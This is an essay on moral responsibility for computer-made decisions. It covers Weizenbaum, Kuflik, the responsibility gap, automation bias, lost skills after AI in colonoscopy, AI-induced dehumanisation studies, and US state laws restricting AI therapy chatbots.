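Weizenbaum had in mind systems like the ones that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. Large teams built them over many years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time anyone used them. Nobody knew all the rules by which such a system reached its results, so any major change was likely to break it. The officials who relied on it still believed they were making policy.

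When Weizenbaum's father invoked the ultimate authority by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, and disagree. He warned that the Pentagon's computer systems had in effect no author to disagree with. *The Limits of Computation* takes this warning to be about how hard it is to contest a computer's decision, which is a fair reading. For example, a tenant who wants to appeal against her eviction needs someone who can tell her why the program chose it.

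Weizenbaum was describing what happens when people treat a machine's output as if no one were responsible for it. He did not mean to excuse anyone. Later in the same article he held computer scientists responsible for what they build and called it thoroughly immoral to say that "if I don't do it, someone else will".

In his 1976 note on the book, Kuipers answered the worry by insisting that a human is responsible for anything a machine does, at least until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He accepted, though, that computers can act in more independent and unexpected ways than other machines. An IBM presentation from 1979, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces, went further, stating that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. That inference is too quick, because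 a person can be accountable for what a machine does, as a landlord is for heating controlled by a thermostat.

Kuipers's rule is more sensible, but it doesn't specify which human is responsible or why, so people could make someone a scapegoat just to satisfy it.

### Six senses of "responsible"

Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, thought that much of the confusion came from the word "responsible". His paper *Computers in control* (1999) distinguished six senses of it.

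| Sense | What it means | Can a computer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being the immediate cause, as a storm is of a fallen oak | Yes |
| Functional role | Doing a job within a system, as the heart pumps blood | Yes |
| Moral accountability | Being someone whom others can ask for reasons, apologies and amends | Not the computers of 1999 |
| Honorific | Taking proper care over how one's conduct affects others | Only if it is morally accountable |
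| Role | Having a task that others have justifiably assigned | Only the functional part |
| Oversight | Reviewing another's work, with the power to back it up, override it or suspend it | Only the functional part |

Kuflik describes moral accountability as a long and open-ended discussion. Someone gives her reasons, considers others she had overlooked and, if hers are not good enough, apologises and tries to make amends. He thinks it would be something like racism to decide in advance that only flesh-and-blood beings could qualify as morally accountable.

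A language model can now produce every line of that discussion, including the apology. But a chatbot that apologises has no means of making amends, and it may repeat the mistake in its next conversation. Kuflik asks how much decision-making accountable people may hand over to computers. His argument doesn't need to settle whether a machine could ever be accountable, which depends on the disputes about moral agency.

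Kuflik also held that programmers make the fundamental decisions and computers only implement them. When Moor pointed out that a program can evolve beyond what its programmers wrote, Kuflik replied that whoever made it capable of evolving must still bear the ultimate responsibility "in some sense". That qualification leaves open whether it would be fair to blame them.

### Transfer and abdication

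One objection Kuflik considered to putting computers in control is that fallible people can't build infallible machines. He cites a 100-line program with 38 million possible paths through it, far more than anyone could test. Having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs helps less than you would hope, because programmers often make the same mistakes. In October 1960, the American missile-warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

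This complaint is about a limit of competence. Kuflik responded by proposing to keep computer control mainly to work where mistakes don't endanger anyone, at least for now. Where lives are at stake but people would do even worse, he would accept computer control if people could step in.

The other complaint is that people should do some things themselves even if a machine would do them better. Kuflik imagines a program that knows what your mother would like for her birthday, orders it and pays for it. She gets a good present, but you have hardly thought about her. This objection of principle is convincing for presents but much less so for hospitals, because a present is partly valuable for the thought behind it, while a diagnosis is meant to find out what is wrong with the patient.

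Kuflik allows people to hand over a good deal of authority to computers under certain conditions. He compares the computer to a doctor. It is rational to let a well-recommended doctor guide your treatment, but it would be an abdication to keep obeying him when he is drunk and rambling. On this view, handing over authority is rational if you have good grounds for trusting the expert, stay alert to signs that the trust is misplaced, and can take the authority back.

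A pilot with unlimited power to override the autopilot might use it to save a little fuel, and do harm. Kuflik would often prefer to limit that power to clear emergencies, such as a plane heading into the side of a mountain. He accepts that people may sometimes have to give up even this limited power, but says they may never give up background oversight, the power to review the system's record from time to time and withdraw it from service. His position is therefore closer to Moor's than it first seems. Moor rejected the maxim against computer decisions that people can't override, but he still gave people a "continuing responsibility" to question the computer's competence.

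The comparison with a drunk doctor makes oversight look too easy, because the people using a program can't tell just by looking that it has started to miss slightly more cancers than it did last year. To find out, somebody has to follow up the patients and count the missed cases. A hospital that can switch the program off but doesn't keep these records has in practice given up its responsibility, whatever its policy says.

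### Designing systems so that people keep responsibility

In a 1992 paper that Weckert (2007) reprints alongside Kuflik's in *Computer Ethics*, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers can't be morally responsible because they have no intentions of their own. They held that good design should keep users aware of this. A badly designed system can give people such a mechanical role that they stop feeling responsible for the results. It can also seem so much like a person that they consider it responsible. In a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, operators expected an advice program to know about the broken cooling system without being told, even though they had learned about the program's limits.

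Friedman and Kahn's main example is APACHE, a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support from intensive care patients, which no hospital was yet using with patients. If APACHE switched off the machines itself, the staff could distance themselves from the death. At least some of its developers wanted it only to give advice, because the decision often depends on more than a patient's physiological data. Limiting it to advice would also seem to keep the staff responsible, but Friedman and Kahn thought this arrangement might not last. If the advice kept proving good, doctors would come to trust it and act on it almost automatically. APACHE would then be making the decisions, although nobody had chosen that, and challenging it would mean challenging the medical community.

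This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the distinction between advice and delegation, as the best version of Weizenbaum's argument does. A hospital can officially treat a computer's output as advice for years after its doctors have begun to let the computer decide.

Friedman and Kahn recommended interfaces that don't imitate people, and they wanted future users to take part in the design, as a group of nurses had done with their hospital's record system. Chatbot makers have largely built interfaces that do imitate people. The advice is good, but it seems too weak for the APACHE case, because a plainer interface won't relieve the pressure a junior doctor faces from her colleagues when she doubts the system's recommendation.

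### The responsibility gap

Kuflik had assumed that some human always bears the ultimate responsibility. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, denied this for machines that learn. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), runs:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
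2. Some machines change their own behaviour as they learn, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. If a careless programmer caused the harm but nobody can work out which one, there is no gap, because that programmer could fairly be held responsible if found.

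One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer a great deal, yet Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. An expert could check every diagnosis, but Matthias replies that the program was built for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine came with one. That is true of a remote clinic, but many hospitals use such programs to help the experts they already have.

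The second step is plausible for current language models too, even when they don't keep learning during use, because nobody wrote the rules by which they respond. The step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had enough control" is weaker. A brewery can't predict which of its lorries will crash, but it can reduce the risk by servicing their brakes more often.

### A doctor who follows a reliable system

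Suppose a hospital has a program that reads heart scans correctly 98 times in 100, while its doctors on their own are right 90 times in 100. The program clears a man's scan. His doctor looks at it, sees nothing to contradict the program and sends him home, where he dies of a condition that was faintly visible on the scan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise. The doctor contributed by sending him home, and she was free to keep him in unless the hospital punishes doctors who depart from the program. She knew that the program was wrong in about 2% of cases but had no way of telling that this was one of them, so blaming her would be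 unfair. If the programmers tested their work properly, and the hospital bought the program because it made far fewer mistakes, blaming them seems unfair too, and this looks like a true responsibility gap.

If the same doctor had read the scan without the program and missed the same faint sign, as most good doctors would have, nobody would be to blame for the man's death either. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and says that society bears the loss from such accidents. So harm without blame is not new, and the responsibility gap can't be quite as alarming as its name suggests.

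But when a doctor follows the program, the widow loses an explanation from the one who made the judgement. A doctor who misread the scan herself could explain what she saw and why it looked harmless, while one who followed the program can say only that its record was better than hers. This is close to Susienka's complaint that nobody has borne the moral weight.

Small changes to the case close the responsibility gap. If the man was 84 and the hospital had never checked how well the program worked for patients over 80, the hospital is to blame. If he had complained of chest pain and the doctor didn't pass that on, the doctor is to blame. True gaps probably exist, but only when everyone involved behaved well, which is less common than the companies involved want people to believe.

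### Designers, owners and institutions

The Therac-25 radiation machine shows that many people can share responsibility for a computer's error. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate follow-up of earlier accidents. They found it hard to blame any one person because many people could have acted differently. This is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held responsible.

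The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she listed three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. She proposed strict liability for software that greatly affects people, which would require its producers to compensate victims even if nobody could prove fault.

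Strict liability is a good answer to Matthias's worry about fairness. A company that sells the scan-reading program, profits from it and knows in advance that it will have to pay for errors can't complain that it didn't foresee a particular one. Statistics about the program's performance help here, because the company can measure the error rate before it decides to sell, and a hospital can ask about it before it buys. Matthias thought such statistics were no help with responsibility, because they don't guarantee against any particular error.

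People want more than money from whoever is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, giving moral reasons, answering to the public, and feeling a duty to prevent harm. An institution can do a lot about the last three. The hospital can investigate the man's death, tell his widow what it finds, publish the program's error rate and put a named person in charge of lowering it. If nobody did wrong, the gap in blame remains, and the hospital shouldn't blame someone just to close it.

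Weizenbaum's warning is too strong as a prediction, because institutions can keep responsibility from disappearing by making sure someone accepts it beforehand. The systems he described were worse than a responsible hospital's systems, because nobody fully understood them or could safely make major changes to them.

### Why supervisors defer

Having a person approve every decision a computer makes puts responsibility on that person only if they would notice a bad decision. Many organisations hope to avoid the problem of responsibility this way.

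People often accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 40 people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Thirty-nine of them followed incorrect prompts from the computer, although other information contradicted the prompts and they could have checked.

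Those were simple laboratory tasks, but recent work with professionals is not much more reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
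|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, and ratings in an experiment have no consequences for patients. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a specialist who signs off on a computer's suggestions will catch most of the errors.

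Deferring to the program can also be reasonable. Take the hospital's scans again, and suppose that each is either healthy or not and that the doctor and the program make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the program will be right and the doctor wrong in 98, and the reverse will be true in 18. When they disagree, the program is right about 84% of the time. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to defer, but if she always does, her signature never changes the result. The better the program gets, the stronger her reason to defer. She can improve on it only if she can tell which disagreements are among the 18, which usually requires information the program doesn't have.

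People can also defer to a computer system they aren't using. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which had an advanced system for tracking aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby ships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains assumed that the Vincennes had better information and so didn't dispute its identification.

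### Blame without control

A supervisor who can't realistically catch an error may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the supervisor protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

Cummings gives a military example of how little control a supervisor can have. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. They were part of the causal chain, but they had little chance to find out the facts and hardly any time to choose. By the usual conditions for moral responsibility, most of the blame belongs to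 whoever decided to give them only ten seconds.

The same thing can happen in a civilian office. A benefits clerk who must approve a recommendation every two minutes, and justify each refusal to her manager, can formally refuse but has little power to do so in practice. If a family wrongly loses its income, the agency can point to her signature. Her sign-off is then worse than an open admission that nobody is responsible, because having someone to blame removes the pressure to find out what went wrong.

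### What a signature would need

A supervisor should be responsible for a decision only as far as she could have changed it for good reasons. She needs enough time to look at the case, information that the program doesn't have, and the authority to refuse without suffering for it. Recording her own view before seeing the program's recommendation would probably also help. She might still follow the recommendation, but the hospital would have a record of the disagreements and could learn which kinds she tends to get right.

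Holding people to account can also help, depending on what they have to justify. In a later experiment that Cummings describes, Skitka and colleagues made participants in a flight simulation justify their strategies and results. These participants followed fewer wrong prompts, missed fewer problems the computer had failed to flag, and did better overall. A manager who demands a justification only when staff disagree with the computer would presumably get the opposite result. Requiring more signatures may not help, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task, and each may count on the others to check.

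The most useful test, which is also quite inexpensive, is for an organisation to slip cases with known errors into the supervisor's normal work, making sure that no real person is affected, and count how many she catches. If she catches 18 out of 20, her approval is some evidence that a decision is sound. If she catches two, the system is effectively automated, and the organisation should take responsibility for the errors instead of blaming her.

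## Effects on people's self-image and skills

Relying on computers may also change people, including the supervisors who are supposed to catch a computer's mistakes. Among these effects, Weizenbaum most feared a change in how people see themselves.

### The cultural argument

Besides his fear for the patients themselves, Weizenbaum predicted that machine therapy would induce "an image of what it means to be human" that would cost human culture far too much. That harm would fall on everyone, including people who never see a therapist. He didn't set out the steps, but the argument seems to run:

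1. If machines give therapy, people will conclude that a machine can do whatever one person does for another in distress.
2. They will then come to think of human beings as a kind of machine.
3. A society that thinks this way treats people worse.
4. This damage outweighs the benefit to patients.

Antibiotics have a similar problem. Each prescription may help the patient who takes it, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones would miss much of this harm, because both groups are exposed to the same bacteria.

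This is an argument for a limit in principle, because better computer therapy wouldn't remove the harm. But it depends on a prediction about what people will believe and do, and that prediction could be wrong.

Lederberg (1976) doubted that a mechanical view of people leads to cruelty, and thought Weizenbaum's experience of Nazi Germany had influenced his position. He replied that the most savage tyrannies, including Nazism, "had no doubt about a unique elan-vital", or life force, but believed that their own people or creed had more than an equal share of it. He added that those who study the mechanisms of life are overawed by its complexity, and too busy learning about it to fight holy wars.

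Lederberg's history shows that believing in a special life force doesn't stop people from committing atrocities, but not that the opposite belief is harmless. His remark about scientists also concerns people who have spent years studying living things, and someone who gets the idea that people are machines from a therapy app hasn't had that education.

Kuipers was more worried, although he worked on AI himself. He thought that encouraging the belief that man is "only a machine" would be bad because it would weaken the ethical standing of humans, since people apparently owe much less to a machine than to a human being. He wanted AI researchers to stress that their work increases respect for people by showing how good they are at problems that are very hard to compute.

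Kuipers feared people would reason that humans are machines, that we owe machines little, and that we therefore owe humans little. This reasoning is bad because we owe a toaster nothing on the grounds that it has no feelings or interests, and people have both, whatever they are made of. In *Men, Machines, Materialism, and Morality* (1966), which Weckert reprints, the philosopher Peter Manicas argued similarly that if people have dignity, it is because they feel, think and create, and that a theory about what lies behind these abilities doesn't take them away. But he accepted that people's view of reality is linked, psychologically or historically, to the rules they live by. People may therefore draw the bad inference anyway, and psychologists can test whether they do.

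There is some evidence that people accept worse treatment of those they see as machine-like. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, ran eight studies with 5,923 participants. In the first five, participants objected less to the exploitation of workers who seemed to lack emotion and warmth. These results support the third step of the argument, but they don't show whether machines cause people to see one another this way.

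### Emotional machines and the treatment of people

In the first of five main studies in *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024), 195 people watched a video of a robot called Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsule rooms and make warehouse staff wear tracking wristbands.

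The third study relates most closely to Weizenbaum's fear. Its 651 participants each read about one of three fictional programs. One gave therapy and responded to subtle emotions, another diagnosed illness, and the third only summarised questionnaires. People who read about the therapy program dehumanised others more, mainly by rating people in general as more superficial and mechanical. Reading about the diagnostic program had no significant effect, though participants credited it with considerable intelligence.

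In the fourth study, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. They also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose an Amazon or a Costco gift card as a possible prize. In the fifth, 331 people read about a virtual assistant, then said whether they would give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff.

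| What Kim and McGill measured | More emotional machine | Comparison machine |
|---|---|---|
| Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Dehumanisation of people in general, third study (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Humanness of a random stranger (0 to 100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Humanness of a human operator (0 to 100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| Donated the bonus | 37% | 50% |

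The comparison in the third study is with the questionnaire program.

Kim and McGill explain these results by assimilation, in which an example affects people's picture of the whole group. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one in a scandal. Similarly, an emotional machine seems human enough to affect people's picture of humanity. But people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, so it lowers their estimate of people.

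The second study, with 451 participants, supports this explanation. People who saw the robot dance dehumanised others more than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99), but the effect reversed (2.83 against 3.16) when the description gave the robot abilities that no human has, such as X-ray vision. If people had simply felt inferior to the machine, the extra abilities should have increased dehumanisation.

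These effects are small, and the researchers measured them within a single survey. None of the participants had therapy from a machine. The fourth study also lacked a group that read something neutral, so we can't tell whether one article lowered the ratings or the other raised them. The article about emotionally limited AI may have raised readers' opinion of people by saying that machines lack "intrinsic human empathy and intuition".

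The dehumanisation scale is another reason for caution, because calling people superficial and cold is also an insult. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports that apparent effects of denying someone's humanity may really come from thinking badly of their character. In Kim and McGill's first study, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they viewed humans in general.

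Other research finds a similar pattern. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports that people who use devices with humanlike characteristics tend both to see more humanity in objects and to dehumanise other people more. The research can't establish whether the devices cause this or whether people who already think this way are more likely to use them.

If the effect is real, companies may be able to reduce it. LSE (2025) recommends that they emphasise how AI differs from people and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person, which resembles Friedman and Kahn's advice against interfaces that imitate people. If this worked, it would weaken Weizenbaum's argument, because the harm would come from how the machine is presented rather than from its use in therapy. However, it could also make a therapy chatbot less comforting, since the warmth that comforts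 people may be what lowers their view of one another.

### Why other experiments point a different way

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, found a reaction to AI that Weizenbaum might have welcomed. They listed 20 human attributes: ten they thought AI shared, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as love, humour and morality. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

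In experiments by Santoro and Monin, people who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). The researchers had also expected them to rate attributes shared with AI as less essential, but they didn't. Santoro and Monin's own summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports this pattern from four experiments with nearly 5,000 people.

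In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about their ability to act and to feel, before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated their own abilities higher but thought these abilities were less uniquely human. Some of that change could come from answering the same questions twice.

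These results can be reconciled because the researchers asked different questions. A person can believe that love is essential to being human, that machines might one day feel it, and that a stranger on the phone feels little. Only the last belief is likely to make them rude to the stranger. Jacobs and colleagues also asked people about their own minds, while Kim and McGill asked about other people's and left the effect on self-image to future research. People may well protect their opinion of themselves more than their opinion of strangers.

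The machines also differed. An article about AI's general progress presents AI as a rival, and readers can set themselves apart from it by valuing love and morality more. Kim and McGill's emotional machines seemed to have some of those qualities, which makes it harder for people to distinguish themselves that way. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, anticipates that people may respond in either way, by looking for new traits that set them apart or by adopting a more mechanical view of human nature.

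Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI before ChatGPT became widely known. Their reaction may not last if machines seem to acquire one distinctively human trait after another, and the researchers wonder whether people will get used to AI and stop revising their view of what sets humans apart.

The evidence therefore gives some support to Weizenbaum's second step, but it is far from showing a change in culture. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) likewise finds that the case for robots dehumanising people rests more on conceptual arguments than on direct evidence. Researchers could test this better by following regions that introduce machine therapy in different years and regularly asking residents who have never used it how they regard and treat strangers. If Weizenbaum was right, attitudes should worsen first in the regions that introduced it first.

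### Lenman on becoming redundant

James Lenman, then a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, argues in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001) that people might lose something by handing tasks to machines even if their view of humanity stayed the same. He begins with a story in which a program called BRANDENBURG VII composes 24 million hours of superb music. Machines then replace scientists, conversation partners and lovers. Aliens who arrive in the year 3000 find no people, but the machines are still writing symphonies and proving theorems.

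Lenman argues that the value of many goods depends on who produces them and whether we helped produce them. Conversation is his clearest example. A machine could talk exactly like a friend, but you couldn't cheer it up, and it wouldn't care about your illness or your pay rise. A birthday present loses its point for a similar reason when it is automatic, as in Kuflik's example.

One objection is that a car is just a car, whoever builds it. Lenman replies by imagining a family that lives in a cave and produces only meals. Once inventions have reduced the work, either a few members can do all of it or everyone can do a little. He thinks sharing the work is better for all of them, even if everyone eats equally well either way. A member who never contributes is like the only guest who brings nothing to a dinner where everyone else has cooked a dish.

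Lenman extends this to everything an economy produces, and concludes that machines may improve our lives "in the currency of convenience" but worsen them "in the currency of significance". He also adds to Weizenbaum's rule about whole persons. Kant held that people are never merely means, but Lenman thinks being useful to others is one of the most important things about us. On his view, a society that met all our needs and asked nothing of us would dehumanise us too.

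The friendship and purpose people get from work are a good reason to share it out, but a weak reason to keep a decision in human hands when someone's life depends on it. Suppose volunteers run a village lifeboat, and a robot boat would save two more people a year. Whatever the work may give the crew, it can't justify two more deaths a year. The volunteers could instead maintain the robot boat and look after the people it brings ashore.

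Lenman's argument is stronger when the human contribution is part of what the recipient needs. Some clients want a therapist who is glad when they get better, and a machine that relieved their symptoms wouldn't give them that. But teaching notes from the University of Warwick suggest that people may gain from having a machine help with personal hygiene, because they sometimes need that help but don't want another human there.

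### Whether moral skill needs practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people acquire moral skills through practice, much as they learn a craft, and that technology can take that practice away. A new judge, for example, has to learn which hardships excuse an offence and which merely explain it. If a program decides all the ordinary cases, she may have little experience to draw on when she gets an unusual one. Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills, depending on how people use it. The judge might learn a good deal from a program that asked her what she had overlooked.

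Her argument fits what we know about other skills, but practice helps only if people can learn from their mistakes. Judges seldom find out what would have happened under a lighter sentence, so twenty years of practice may make them more confident without improving their judgment. The argument also doesn't establish how much practice people need. Susienka feared a similar loss among citizens.

Losing technical skill can be dangerous when a computer's answer is wrong. The engineer Henry Petroski, whom Kuflik quotes, noted that engineers used to build in extra strength because calculating stresses by hand took so long. With a computer, they can cut a structure's weight until every part carries its maximum stress. If someone has modelled the structure wrongly, an engineer with no feel for it is unlikely to notice suspicious numbers.

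### Colonoscopy after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. For examinations done without AI, they compared the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

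*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that that share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change appeared within months.

But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else might explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The patients examined without AI may also have had fewer adenomas to find, if staff tended to use AI for those more likely to have them. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce"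 detection without it.

The review found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Trials that plan their measurements in advance, such as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), are a better way to investigate this than studying old records.

A hospital also has to consider how much AI helps while it is in use. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 procedures, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. The improvement was mainly in very small growths, and AI made no significant difference to finding advanced adenomas.

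If a hospital gained those 2.2 points with AI and lost 6 points without it, it would have to use AI in nearly three-quarters of its examinations to break even. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different hospitals, but it suggests that a hospital that uses AI occasionally could end up worse off than one that uses it nearly always or never.

Heavy use of AI may also erode the skills people need to supervise it. An expert reaction from the Science Media Centre noted that people might not care about lost skill if AI finds more cancers, but that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale without supervision.

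### Keeping people in practice

The hospital in the earlier example, where doctors make 100 errors in 1,000 cases and the computer makes 40, could reserve one case in 20 for doctors to decide alone. That would add about three errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose doctors' error rate would rise from 10% to 16% without this practice. The practice would then prevent 60 errors per 1,000 cases that doctors handled while the computer was down. That would make up for the extra errors only if the computer was down for at least about one case in 20, which would make it very unreliable.

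Doctors could practise more safely by recording their own view before seeing the computer's, then checking their view against later test results. Judges seldom have such results, so a judge who compared her answers with a program's might only learn to agree with the program.

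## Limits drawn in law and practice

Legislatures, courts and diplomats have started to limit what computers may decide, and their rules fall into four types. Some rules bar machines from a role altogether. Others let a program do the work but require a person to approve the result. A third type lets the program decide but gives anyone affected a right to human review, so a person looks at the case only on request. Disclosure rules require only that people be told they are dealing with a machine.

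Suppose a computer program refuses a woman's claim for benefits. If the law bars computers from this role, the office broke it by letting the program assess her at all. Under a strict sign-off rule, a clerk must have agreed to the refusal before the office sent the letter. If she only has a right to review, the refusal stands until she asks for a clerk to review it, which she may never do if she is ill or doesn't know she can. A disclosure rule only requires the office to tell her in the letter that it used a program.

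### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois has enacted much of the ban on computer therapists that Weizenbaum wanted. The General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which became law in 2025, bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

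The law also bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also help with notes. If it works from a recorded or transcribed session, the professional must first tell the client in writing and get the client's consent.

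The strangest item is a flat ban on letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist who used a program to flag transcripts in which a client sounded suicidal would apparently break the law, even if she checked every flag herself. The ban goes further than the best version of Weizenbaum's argument, under which people may take advice from computers. The definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so on its face the ban doesn't apply to a psychiatrist who does the same thing.

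The Illinois law is much looser outside the clinic. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Someone who tells an ordinary chatbot about her divorce breaks no rule. The chatbot's maker does so only if the conversation counts as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" her mental health, and a company that never calls its product therapy has a decent argument that the conversation doesn't. The law may therefore block a program that researchers built for therapy and tested in a trial, while people go on confiding in general chatbots not designed for therapy.

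### Other states and California's vetoed bill

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that other states had followed, even though President Trump had warned them not to regulate AI. How many have banned AI therapy depends on what counts as a ban. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for an app maker's website, includes only laws whose official text Moen could read. It leaves out Colorado and Maine but adds Utah, which allows and regulates mental health chatbots. The table follows Moen.

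| State | What the law forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Selling or sharing what users type; failing to disclose that the chatbot is AI | In force since May 2025 |
| Nevada | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI programmed to do a mental health professional's work | In force since July 2025 |
| Illinois | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force since August 2025 |
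| Rhode Island | Much the same as Illinois | In force since June 2026 |
| Vermont | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Passed in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one | In force since July 2026 |

Tennessee's law restricts what a company may claim about its chatbot but not what the chatbot may do, so it is closer to a disclosure rule than to a ban on AI therapy.

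California nearly passed a law of its own. LegiScan's *CA SB903* records that the bill passed the state Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), anyone using AI in psychotherapy would have needed a licensed professional to review and approve its diagnoses, treatment plans and readings of a patient's emotions. Unlike Illinois's law, the bill would have let AI talk to patients therapeutically without that approval if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law.

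The bill's supporters described it in stricter terms than its text used. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, said in a California Senate press release that AI can be a tool but "cannot be the professional itself", which sounds like a limit of principle. His bill would still have let a cleared program treat patients in conversation. The head of the California Psychological Association said that a chatbot can't provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy requires. Of these three objections, better software might meet the one about judgement, and a company could meet much of the one about accountability by accepting liability. Only the lack of human connection would count against a program however well it performed.

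### The people who already use chatbots

Many people already use AI for emotional support without waiting for a cleared program. Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used AI chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten users found the advice helpful. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that about a third of adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

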